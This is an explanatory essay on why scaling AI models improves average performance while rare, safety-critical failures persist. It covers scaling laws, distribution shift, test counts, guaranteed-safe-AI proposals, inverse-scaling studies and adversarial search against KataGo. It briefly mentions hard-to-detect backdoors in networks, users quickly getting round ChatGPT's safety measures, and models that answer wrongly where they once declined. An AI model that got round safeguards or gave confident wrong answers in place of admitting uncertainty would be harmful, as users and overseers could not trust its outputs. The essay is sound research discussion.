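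*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) lists the fitted values as E = 1.693, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives a loss of 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.92. Ten times as many parameters and tokens would take about 100 times the computation and reduce the loss to 1.81, halving the part that scale can remove.

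The law lets developers forecast a model's average loss on a fixed distribution of text before they train it. But two models with the same average loss can fail on different cases, and the formula doesn't account for how serious an error is. Some tasks also don't follow the overall trend. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions inverse scaling, in which performance on a task gets worse as scale grows.

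There is also a theoretical reason to expect rare cases to improve last. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, Brill (2024) treats a natural dataset as a collection of clusters, each requiring its own behaviour, such as writing a sonnet or choosing a chess move. Citing Sutton, he assumes a general-purpose learner without built-in knowledge of the task. In his main case, the size of a cluster falls with the square of its rank, so the tenth-largest is a hundredth the size of the largest. A model that minimises average loss gives its capacity to the largest clusters first and none to those beyond a certain rank.

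Suppose such a model has fully learned the 100 largest clusters. If each cluster adds to the loss in proportion to its size, the model has removed about 99.4% of the loss that learning can remove. Yet it is no better on cluster 101 than when training began. A model with ten times the capacity would reach roughly the thousandth cluster if the clusters are easy to learn. Larger models therefore learn rarer cases, but in order of how common the cases are rather than how much harm an error would cause. Developers can change this order by adding examples of rare hazards to the training data. Brill tested the theory only on small artificial datasets.

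### When rare cases become common

A low average is even less reassuring when the cases change between testing and use. Suppose a system fails on 0.1% of cases under the test distribution, P, and that it always fails in one region of cases with a probability of 0.0005, such as driving into low sun on a wet road. The region accounts for half of the system's errors, but testers meet it only about five times in 10,000 cases. Now suppose the system moves to a place where the region makes up 5% of cases, and call the new distribution Q. The error rate becomes

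0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%, which is 50 times the rate in testing, although the system is exactly the same.

A general bound limits how bad this can get. Let p and q be the probabilities of a case under P and Q. Then

risk under Q ≤ (largest value of q/p) × risk under P.

The bound holds because each case contributes q/p times as much to the risk under Q as it does under P, so the total risk can grow by at most the largest such ratio. In the example, the region becomes 100 times as common and everything else becomes slightly rarer, so the bound is 100 × 0.1% = 10%. The actual risk is about half of that because half of the original errors fell outside the region.

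The first section's cap on tail error (average error divided by the frequency of hazardous cases) is this bound applied to a Q that contains only hazardous cases. If Q contains cases that never occur under P, the ratio is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the error. If Q can be any distribution, an opponent could present the system's worst case every time. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that performing well on every distribution is therefore the same as performing well in the worst case.

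To use the bound, an engineer has to estimate how much more common each kind of case might become. Test results from P cannot provide that estimate, because it depends on the world rather than on the system.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability r on each of n independent trials. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − r)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on r with 95% confidence, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

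(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, which gives r ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the earlier figure of 300 hazardous cases without a failure for a limit of 1%. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, testers need about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, they need about 4.7 million.

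In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. That is fair only in a weak sense of "probably", since the 95% upper confidence limit is three per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the result would stop applying if other motorists got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them.

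The derivation does not depend on how people built the system. If testing is the only evidence, a program of hand-written rules needs the same three million trials as a neural network. For some hand-written programs, a proof can replace the trials. A speed limiter that outputs the requested speed or 30 mph, whichever is lower, will never output more than 30, and anyone can prove this from its one line of code. But few useful systems are that simple. A rule book with thousands of interacting exceptions may be almost as hard to prove anything about as a network, and researchers have proved some properties of neural networks too.

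Redundancy can also reduce the amount of testing needed. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, if two components fail independently, their failure rates multiply. If a camera and a radar each miss an obstacle once in a thousand cases, both would miss it only once in a million, and testers could check each with about 3,000 trials without a failure. However, the calculation depends heavily on independence. If 1% of the camera's failures come from something that also blinds the radar, such as heavy snow, both fail at least once in 100,000 cases, ten times the calculated rate. A hand-written check beside a learned system may help because the two are likely to fail for different reasons, but somebody still has to show that they do.

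### Exact learning

György and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that statistical learning, the usual approach, is not enough for tasks in which every answer has to be right. Statistical learning aims for a low average loss over some distribution. They want researchers to aim for exact learning, which means a correct answer to every valid input.

One of their examples uses two rules for comparing a pair of 32-bit whole numbers. One rule answers "yes" if the left number is at least as large as the right, and the other answers "yes" only if the left number is strictly larger. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 4.3 billion random pairs. A learner that has seen no equal pairs has no evidence about which rule is correct. György and colleagues prove that with fewer than about two billion random examples, any learner will fail to identify at least one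 of the two rules at least a quarter of the time.

A learner that settles on the wrong rule is wrong on fewer than one in four billion random pairs, but it is wrong on every tie. Ties are much more common in real life, for example when a doctor prescribes exactly the maximum permitted dose. A programmer can write the correct rule in one line, which is also easier to verify than a network. Checking a network on every pair would take 2⁶⁴ trials, or nearly 600 years at a billion trials per second.

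In this theory, generality can increase the number of examples a learner needs. Many learners are symmetric, meaning they have no built-in preference between certain alternatives. For instance, swapping "yes" and "no" throughout the training data also swaps the learner's predictions. A symmetric learner needs enough examples to rule out each alternative it treats as equally good. György and colleagues show that this makes the comparison rule hard to learn for standard neural networks in particular. This is close to a formal argument against leaving knowledge out, because built-in knowledge can break the symmetry.

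But György and colleagues would rather change how systems learn than have people write the rules by hand. They cite Sutton's essay for the worry that a formal language designed by humans may limit the whole system, and they think natural language varies too much to handle without learning. In one experiment, they trained a transformer on logic puzzles from one generator and tested it on puzzles from another. Earlier researchers had found that near-perfect accuracy on one generator's puzzles did not carry over to the other's. When the training examples included the reasoning steps, accuracy was 100% on puzzles from the training generator and 99.9% on puzzles from the other. The second result is a great improvement, but it is still not exact.

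A popular compromise is to have a learned system translate each problem into a formal language, then use a hand-built reasoner that makes no logical mistakes. György and colleagues object that the translator then has to be flawless, because the reasoner will solve the wrong problem if the translation is wrong. They cite a system that correctly translated 76% of mathematical statements from familiar material and 46% from unfamiliar material.

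The case for exact learning is strongest in arithmetic, logic and software, where every valid input has a definite correct answer. György and colleagues accept that exactness is impossible in general where only data define the answer, as in image recognition. They also acknowledge that the reasoning failures critics report often disappear in newer models. Their proofs do not depend on those failures, but the proofs concern learning from random examples. Developers can avoid much of the difficulty by selecting the examples or letting a model call a calculator.

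### Guarantees from a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees for AI systems that act in the world. The group includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
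- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot provide this kind of assurance. People who try to provoke failures may miss serious ones, and an attacker could give a network a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers who understood the theory better later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections probably helped too, but the example shows that well-tested equations can support safety in a way that trial and error did not.

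For example, suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. In the world model, the brakes respond within half a second and then slow the vehicle by at least 8 metres per second every second. The specification is that the vehicle never touches the obstacle. The vehicle will travel up to 10 metres before the brakes respond and up to 25 metres while braking. The verifier can therefore prove that a simple supervisor keeps the vehicle safe at this speed if it always brakes while the gap is still more than 35 metres. The proof holds for any driving network, however badly it has learned, provided the supervisor can override it.

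The main objection is that the guarantee holds only where the world model is accurate. On ice, the brakes might slow the vehicle by only 2 metres per second every second. The vehicle would then need 110 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle, even though the proof contains no error. The supervisor also relies on a sensor to measure the gap, so the guarantee no longer holds if the sensor misses the obstacle.

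Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They define the guarantee relative to the world model and allow a range of possible models instead of a single one. They require the model to cover every effect that matters to the specification, if possible by overestimating the danger. In the example, an engineer could assume ice at all times, but then the vehicle would have to keep a gap of 110 metres even on a dry road. Covering every such effect is manageable for brakes but much harder for a system that advises millions of people, because nobody knows how to write down all the ways in which advice can cause harm. The bitter lesson is a good reason to doubt that people will manage to list them by hand.

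*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model of their environment and build a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can analyse. Learning the model would meet Sutton's objection to hand-written ones. But the evidence that a learned model matches the world is again statistical, so distribution shift and the rule of three apply to the model too.

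Even so, a proof changes what people have to test. Engineers can measure the brakes on different surfaces and fit a sensor that detects loss of grip, which is far easier than testing everything the driving network might do. This helps a lot when a safety argument depends on a few assumptions that people can check, but it helps little when the world model is as complicated as the system it is supposed to keep safe.

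### The law of robustness

Defenders of scale also have a theoretical argument about the worst case. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that, under certain assumptions, a network has to be large to fit its training data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible change in the output per unit of change in the input. If it is low, a small change to an input cannot change the output much. The tape on Brooks's stop sign caused an error because the network lacked this property.

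A network with p parameters that fits n training examples of d dimensions each must have a Lipschitz constant (its maximum steepness) of at least the order of √(nd/p). About n parameters are enough to fit the examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about n × d. If d is 100, a network with n parameters must be roughly ten times as steep somewhere as one with 100n parameters could be.

The proof uses a counting argument. On the kind of high-dimensional data that Bubeck and Sellke assume, a smooth function chosen independently of the data stays close to its average almost everywhere. The chance that it matches n noisy labels is therefore tiny, at most about e^(−nd/Lip²), where Lip is its Lipschitz constant. A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the data only if p is at least about nd/Lip². Rearranging this gives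 the bound.

Bubeck and Sellke compare the bound with other researchers' experiments, which used 60,000 images of handwritten digits to train networks to withstand small changes to the images. Accuracy on altered images jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at around three million. The bound suggests that one to ten million are needed. For ImageNet, they estimate that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They call this comparison "highly speculative", partly because they had to guess the effective dimension of the images.

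If the law applies to real systems, an engineer who keeps a network small to make it easier for people to check may also make it more brittle. Training a small network to imitate a large one does not avoid the problem, because the small copy is subject to almost the same bound. This matters for vehicles and small robots, which have little power for computing.

However, the law makes size necessary but not sufficient for smoothness, so a huge network can still be brittle. A smooth network can also be wrong, since one that gave every input the same answer would be perfectly smooth. The law applies only to networks that fit noisy labels more closely than the noise justifies, so developers may be able to avoid it by stopping training early. It also depends on the shape of the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for data in general, on the order of n parameters may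 be enough. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves versions for a wider range of data, including examples that are not independent. Bubeck and Sellke left open how smoothness relates to robust performance on new cases, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) takes up that question.

Other researchers hope to get guarantees by looking inside learned networks. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting renormalisation, a set of methods that physicists use to describe a system at a coarse scale without tracking every detail. The adapted methods would separate the features that matter for a network's behaviour from fine detail and put a limit on how much the ignored detail could change the result. A safety engineer could then reason about a simpler description and know how far to trust it. For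 now this is a research agenda, and the aim is guarantees "or at least diagnostics". It does show that researchers can seek worst-case assurance without writing the knowledge by hand.

### The reliability ceiling

Some errors are beyond the reach of any method because the input does not contain the information needed to avoid them. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for a task:

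R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

X is the input and Y the correct output. The entropy H(Y) measures in bits how uncertain the output is before anyone sees the input. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which the input reduces that uncertainty, so R* is the share of the uncertainty that the input can resolve. Processing X can lose information about Y but cannot create it. R* is therefore a ceiling for every system whose only input is X, including a set of hand-written rules, regardless of architecture or amount of computation.

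R* differs from the success rate. Suppose a road is icy on half of all days and a camera's reading is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is ice. The entropy is 1 bit and the reading supplies about 0.53 bits, so R* is about 0.53. A system that trusts the reading is right 90% of the time, which is the best any system can do from this reading alone.

Majumdar's ceiling also explains the constant E in the scaling law. E is H(Y|X), the average uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known. More parameters and data bring a model's loss closer to E but cannot lower E itself. Majumdar divides the remaining uncertainty into a resolvable part, which further information would remove, and a subjective part, which arises when a task has no single correct answer. For example, another test may resolve uncertainty about a medical diagnosis, while the uncertainty in a request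 for a moving poem is subjective.

Adding information raises the ceiling on performance only if it helps predict the output and isn't already in the input. For a self-driving car, a list of tonight's lane closures meets this condition. A law of physics is the same in every case, so it can't help distinguish one case from another, though it may help a system with limited data get closer to the ceiling. The ceiling is therefore an argument for built-in knowledge only where that knowledge supplies missing information. Even then, a list of closures that changes every night is more like input from an extra sensor than a hand-written rule.

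Like other averages, the ceiling R* can hide rare failures that matter for safety. Suppose a task requires a yes-or-no answer, with both equally likely, and also a warning in one of every 10,000 cases. The warning is so rare that its entropy is only about 0.0015 bits. If the input fully determines the yes-or-no answer but contains no information about whether the warning is needed, R* is still above 99.8%. As Majumdar acknowledges, nobody can observe R* directly in practice, so a developer would find it hard to tell whether a system has reached its ceiling or needs more training.

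If every step of a long output has at least a 0.1% chance of an error that the system can't undo, the chance of an acceptable result after 3,000 steps is at most e⁻³, about 5%. Majumdar shows that checking the output along the way slows this decline, and argues that checks work best where a checker can judge each part before the whole is finished, as with computer code. This gives hand-written checkers a useful role alongside a general model. The bound is pessimistic for agents that notice and correct their own mistakes, so measurements of agents in use are a better guide to how quickly their reliability falls.

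### Where the failures are

Engineers can plan around a failure if they know where it will occur. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies "jagged" AI, which does well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. The paper places tasks along a line. The system has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers between them, so its expected error is zero at those points and greatest in the middle of a gap. Users know how good the system is on average, but not where the gaps are.

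Gans compares the system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 metres and 8 metres, which average 5 metres. Someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Similarly, when the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap. A benchmark that gives every gap equal weight will therefore make the system look more reliable than its users find it.

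In Gans's model, scaling adds known points, which never increases the expected error on any task. Doubling the number of points halves the average error and shrinks the large errors in the same proportion, so general improvement does reach the tail. But the errors remain just as uneven. With twice as many supports, the bridge has spans of 1 and 4 metres, and people still spend 80% of the walk on the long ones. If errors become 100 times as harmful, the system needs 100 times as many known points to be equally worthwhile.

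Calibration can replace some of this scale. If a system is just good enough that a user who cannot see its gaps breaks even, then by Gans's formulas, a user who can see the expected error on each task, and doesn't use the system where that error is too high, gets about a third of the value of a flawless system. The first user would need about 50% more known points to get the same value. This assumes perfect knowledge of the local error, which good overall calibration does not provide, as with system A in the 10,000-case test. Users can also learn from experience where a system works, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways.

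The constant unevenness follows from the assumption that new points land at random. Developers can instead look for gaps and fill them, and Gans treats this as a different kind of investment from scaling. His model doesn't compare scaling with a hand-built alternative. Hand-written rules also leave gaps, such as the ten hazards that system C's team did not foresee.

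## Experiments in which larger models do worse

In experiments, scaling sometimes increases error on a task, although in Gans's model it never increases the expected error on any task. Researchers have been collecting examples of this inverse scaling since 2022, and these are evidence against the idea that a system that improves in general improves on every task.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In 2022 researchers offered $250,000 in prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the results in *Inverse Scaling*. Entrants wrote sets of test questions and could try them on public series of models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. The organisers then ran the entries on models from Anthropic and DeepMind that the entrants had not been able to use, which made it harder to win with a task that relied on a quirk of one series.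 They awarded eleven third prizes and no grand or second prizes.

McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes of worse performance in larger models. A model may repeat a memorised phrase when instructed to write something else. It may imitate mistakes that are common in its training text. It may solve an easier task that resembles the one it was given. The worked examples in the prompt may also be correct but misleading. In each case, a tendency that usually improves text prediction leads to the wrong answer, so a larger model can have a lower average loss, as the scaling laws predict, and still do worse at the task.

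The task called hindsight neglect is an example of the last cause. Each question describes a bet and its odds, states whether the player won, and asks whether taking the bet was the right decision. The answer should depend on the odds and not on luck. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20. The expected value is

0.9 × (−$100) + 0.1 × $20 = −$88,

so the bet was a mistake even if the player happened to win.

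Each question follows ten worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. Two rules fit these examples equally well: "was the expected value positive?" and "did the player make money?" The test questions are ones where the two rules give different answers. A model that guesses gets about half of them right, while a model that has learned the second rule gets none. The inverse scaling most likely occurred because small models were guessing, while larger ones could learn a rule from the examples but learned the wrong one.

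### Curves that turn back up

*Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose as model size increased, and on one it rose throughout. In the same year, OpenAI reported that its earlier models had done worse on hindsight neglect as their size increased, but that GPT-4 answered every question correctly.

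Wei and colleagues suggest that a medium-sized model can do the distracting task but not the real one, while a large enough model can do the real task and ignore the distraction. This explanation fits hindsight neglect well. A score could fall from 50% (guessing) towards 0% (following the wrong rule) and then rise to 100% (following the right rule) as the model improves steadily at learning from examples.

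GPT-4's recovery on hindsight neglect counts in favour of scale, but it also makes larger models harder to predict. Anyone extrapolating from OpenAI's earlier models would have expected GPT-4 to do very badly on the task. Trends can presumably mislead in the other direction too, since McKenzie and colleagues mention tasks on which performance first rises with scale and then falls. Developers now rarely report scores on the eleven tasks, so it is unclear how many current models still do badly on. The questions have also been public for years, so a new model might do well partly because it was trained on them.

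### Wrong answers in place of refusals

A model can become less reliable while its accuracy rises, as Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues argue in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Nature, 2024). They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography, science and the reformatting of information. They classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (a refusal to answer or a reply that does not address the question). The larger models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions, and many of the answers they gave instead were wrong.

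Suppose an old model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The successor gets twice as many right. But if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, the old model scores 30 − 20c and the new one 60 − 35c. The old model is therefore better whenever c exceeds 2, which it often would in medicine or engineering.

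Zhou and colleagues measured the difficulty of questions in ways that matched people's expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum. Errors became more common as the questions got harder, but even the best models made some errors on easy questions, so users could not safely skip checking at any level of difficulty. Even when people checked, they often accepted wrong answers as correct.

The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the results may not apply to the models of 2026. Many of the older models had no training in answering questions and produced text that missed the point, so their avoidance was not always a sign of caution. Developers can train a model to decline when it is unsure, so the shift from refusals to errors probably results at least as much from training choices as from size.

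### Longer reasoning

Developers can also give a model more computation while it is in use, by letting it reason at length before it answers. This usually helps with hard problems such as competition mathematics. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one, the model is told that you have an apple and an orange, given an irrelevant probability about which varieties they are, and asked how many pieces of fruit you have. The longer some models reasoned, the more likely they were to work the probability into the answer instead of replying "two".

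In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their habits. When they reasoned briefly, they relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor, but with longer reasoning they gave more weight to facts that sounded relevant but were less useful, such as hours of sleep. A few worked examples largely corrected this. Anthropic's Claude models were more easily distracted, while OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions but tended to mistake a simple question for a famous problem with similar wording.

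Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to provoke failures, so the results are weak evidence about how often longer reasoning does harm. But they show that a safety engineer cannot assume giving a model more time to think is always safe.

### Problems chosen for the gap

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) looked for inverse scaling in ordinary benchmarks instead of specially written tasks. It tested 31 models, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than models with at least 70 billion. The small models got 66.1% right on these problems and the large ones 41.5%.

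Hakim's explanation is that large models talk themselves out of the right answer. On the 115 problems their responses were about 59% longer than those of small models. To test this, Hakim ran three small and four large models again with an instruction to be brief, which meant fewer than 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points and the small models' fell by 3.1, so the gap shrank from 44.2 points to 14.8. Results varied a lot between benchmarks:

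| Benchmark | Problems selected | Small models' lead, usual prompt | Small models' lead, brief answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 34 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 13 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |
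| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics exams) | 11 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |

The large models moved ahead on the last two benchmarks, which Hakim takes as proof that they had the ability all along. But these reversals rest on 24 problems, and the 7.7-point lead on GSM8K amounts to one problem out of 13. Two of the four "large" models in this part of the study, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, are below Hakim's own size threshold. The large models' 71-point deficit on the easy science questions in ARC-Easy is hard to believe, and the program that extracted the answers may have mishandled long responses.

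Selecting problems by the gap between small and large models also makes that gap look bigger. Hakim counted a problem as inverse scaling if the small models beat the large ones on it, then calculated the average gap from the same answers. Luck that favoured the small models could therefore inflate the average. Hakim even treats the fact that all 115 gaps favour the small models as evidence of a systematic effect, although the selection guarantees it.

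This effect can be large. Suppose 20 small models each have a 50% chance of solving any problem, and six large models each have an 80% chance. If all the errors are independent, the small models will still score higher on about 6% of the problems, by an average of about 12 points. Hakim's average lead per problem is 28 points, so this kind of luck probably doesn't explain all of it. But real models share training data and make many of the same mistakes, so a quirk of a few large models can easily look like an effect of size. Choosing the problems with one set of models and measuring the gap with another would give a better estimate.

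The improvement from brief answers needs similar caution. The large models had done unusually badly on these problems, so almost any new prompt would probably have raised their scores. But the small models had done unusually well, so by the same reasoning a new prompt should have lowered their scores considerably. They lost only 3.1 points, which suggests that brevity did help the large models.

### Vision-language models

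In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger search for inverse scaling in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They gave 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks to 19 models in four families. Within each family, they compared every smaller model with every larger one on each type of question, and counted a case of inverse scaling when the smaller model had a net lead of at least five questions. For example, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 45 jigsaw questions that the 30-billion-parameter model got wrong, and the larger model solved 9 that the smaller one got wrong, which gave the smaller model a net lead of 36 out of 150 questions.

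The 10,434 comparisons included 375 cases (3.6%). The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of comparisons, and by at least five questions in 47.9%.

Many of the 375 cases may be noise. If two equally good models disagree on 26 questions, which is typical of the weaker cases, the smaller one has about a one in six chance of leading by at least five. When Saxena and colleagues repeated six of the strongest comparisons on different hardware, the net lead changed by up to 11 questions. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, 16 cases in favour of the smaller model remained statistically significant, compared with 2,478 in favour of the larger one.

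Larger models clearly do perform worse on some questions, though. Thirteen types of question produced such cases in at least three of the four model families, and one type, which requires comparing two views of a scene, did so in all four. Three of the researchers also checked a sample of 127 questions that a smaller model had got right and a larger one wrong. They judged 84% to be genuine errors by the larger model and attributed the rest to ambiguous questions or faulty answer keys.

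Even where the deficit is real, size may not be the cause. Models in one family can differ in their training data and in the component that processes images. Some of the larger ones use only part of their network for each word. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, has only 3 billion parameters active at a time. Leaving out these models reduces the number of cases from 375 to 193. Cases were rarer still between the smallest and largest models in a family, where the smallest led by five or more questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons.

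A few of the biggest deficits also seem to arise because the larger model makes a systematic mistake while the smaller one does no better than guessing. In the two-view questions, a model may have to say whether the camera moved left or right. When Saxena and colleagues repeated this test, Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model got 51.9% right and its 32-billion-parameter model got 24.1%. Guessing would get about 50%, so the larger model's score suggests that it could detect the movement but often reported it the wrong way round. When asked which of four images was a real photograph, a 2-billion-parameter InternVL model scored 23.5%, about the same as guessing, while the 30-billion-parameter model scored 2.3%. As with hindsight neglect, the smaller model also lacked the skill but avoided a systematic mistake, which is at least easier to find and correct than a random one.

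Other cases are more worrying for safety. On 100 questions about driving scenes, Qwen's 30-billion-parameter model correctly answered every question that the 235-billion-parameter model did, plus 23 that the larger model got wrong. When shown a red traffic light, the largest Qwen model answered "yellow", while the 2-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

In the main test, the models had to answer directly. Saxena and colleagues then asked both models in each of the 375 cases to reason step by step. The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero. It still led by at least five questions in 96 cases (25.6%), while the larger model now led by at least five in 101. Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because the researchers had chosen cases in which the smaller model led. The fall also came partly from the smaller models scoring 3.9 points lower on average when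 they reasoned, while the larger ones gained 5.2. The smaller model's lead survived in about 42% of the cases on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, but in fewer than 8% on the main test of university subjects. Reasoning therefore seems to help less when the difficulty is in perceiving the image.

### Robot world models that expect success

Sutton wants agents to learn their own world models. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 learned world models for robots. Given an image of a scene and either a set of commands or a description of the task, each model generates a video predicting what will happen. Researchers can use these videos to train and test robots without running them, but only if the videos show failures as well as successes.

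Yang and colleagues changed the robot's actions in ways that should make it fail. In one disturbance the hand's commands drop to half strength partway through the task, and in another the hand opens while it is still carrying the object. They then checked whether the predicted video still ended as if nothing had gone wrong. They call this error optimism bias, and their score for failure preservation is the share of disturbed cases in which the model avoids it. Three kinds of model that take motor commands came in two sizes:

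| Model | Normal tasks completed, 2 billion → 14 billion parameters | Failures preserved, 2 billion → 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo | 14% → 18% | 48.7% → 12.8% |
| DreamDojo with extra training on one robot | 92% → 92% | 23.1% → 12.8% |
| Cosmos with extra training on the same robot | 68% → 54% | 17.5% → 15.4% |

The larger model did worse on disturbed cases every time. Extra training had a similar effect on the smaller DreamDojo, which became much better at normal tasks while its failure preservation fell by more than half. Yang and colleagues attribute the bias toward predicting success to the training data, since collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful attempts. A model can then predict most videos well by showing the robot succeeding, even if its predictions depend little on the exact commands.

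The evidence for an effect of model size is weaker than it looks in the table. The scores look like fractions of about 39 tests per model. If so, one version of the original DreamDojo preserved 19 failures and the other preserved 5, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance, but the other two differences are about four tests and one test.

The scoring may also have favoured the smaller models. An AI judge compared late frames from the normal and disturbed videos and counted the failure as preserved if the object was in a different place or state. A garbled video could pass this test by accident, and the smaller DreamDojo was worse at keeping objects consistent from frame to frame. On clips that people had labelled, the judge missed about 22% of the false successes from the smaller DreamDojo and 11% of those from the larger one. For the pair with extra training, that difference alone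 could explain the gap.

Some of the models that take written instructions did much better, and Wan 2.1 preserved 87.2% of failures. But its instructions described the failure, for instance by saying that the robot lets go too early, which made the test far easier than working out from a list of joint positions that an apple will fall. The safest conclusion is that greater size did not eliminate optimism bias in these models. The evidence on whether it makes the bias worse comes largely from one pair of models.

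### What would show a need for hand-written knowledge

These experiments refute the claim that scale improves performance on every task. They give much less support to the claim that people should write world knowledge into AI systems, because none of them included a system with hand-written knowledge. In each case, the large model did worse than another learned model, or worse than it did itself with a different prompt or less time to reason. A 4-billion-parameter network has no more physics or geometry written into it by hand than a 30-billion-parameter one.

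The remedies that worked were also general. Hindsight neglect disappeared in a larger model, a few worked examples corrected the predictions of grades, and shorter answers helped on some problems while step-by-step reasoning helped on others. A person wrote the instruction to be brief, but it contains no facts about mathematics or science. For the robot models, Yang and colleagues suggest training on failures, contrasting successful and failing actions during training, and adding physical constraints that rule out impossible motion. Only the last would involve hand-specified knowledge, and they tested none of the three.

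Hand-written knowledge might help in some of these cases. For hindsight neglect, a programmer could write the expected-value formula in one line, and luck would never affect its result. But the questions are in prose, so a learned system would first have to extract the odds and the stakes correctly. The formula also could not improve GPT-4's accuracy, because GPT-4 already answered every question correctly.

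The robot models are a more promising case. A conventional physics simulator calculates contact and friction from equations, so it wouldn't predict success just because most recordings show it. It might still be wrong about how slippery an apple is or where the apple is in the picture. Researchers could run the same disturbed commands through the simulator, the learned models and a real robot. If the simulator predicted the real failures better, that would be direct evidence for built-in knowledge in this task. The experiment would also test MiraBench's assumption that the disturbances always cause failure, since a robot with a weakened grip might sometimes keep hold of a light object.

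Anyone who replaces a model with a larger one should test the new model on the cases that matter. Suppose a vehicle relies on 20 separate visual skills, and each has a 3.6% chance of getting worse, the rate Saxena and colleagues found. If the declines are independent, there is a 52% chance that at least one skill gets worse. The chance is about 3% if we count only the declines that remained significant after correction. In either case, the overall score would probably rise, so engineers could not rely on it to detect the decline. If tests did reveal one, they could add a hand-written check for that skill, but they could also keep the old model for it or train the new one on more examples.

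## Searching for failures in superhuman Go programs

A fixed set of questions reveals only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Researchers can look for others by training an opponent solely to make a system lose. Go is a good test case because it is one of Sutton's examples, its rules are exact, and programs that learned by playing themselves now beat the best professionals in ordinary games. Go is also competitive, so self-play already rewards a program for finding weaknesses and fixing its own. If excellent average performance leads to good worst-case performance in any domain, it should in Go.

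### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo, first released in 2019, is among the strongest Go programs, and anyone can download it. Like AlphaZero, it combines a neural network with search. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With a few hundred visits per move, KataGo is stronger than any human player.

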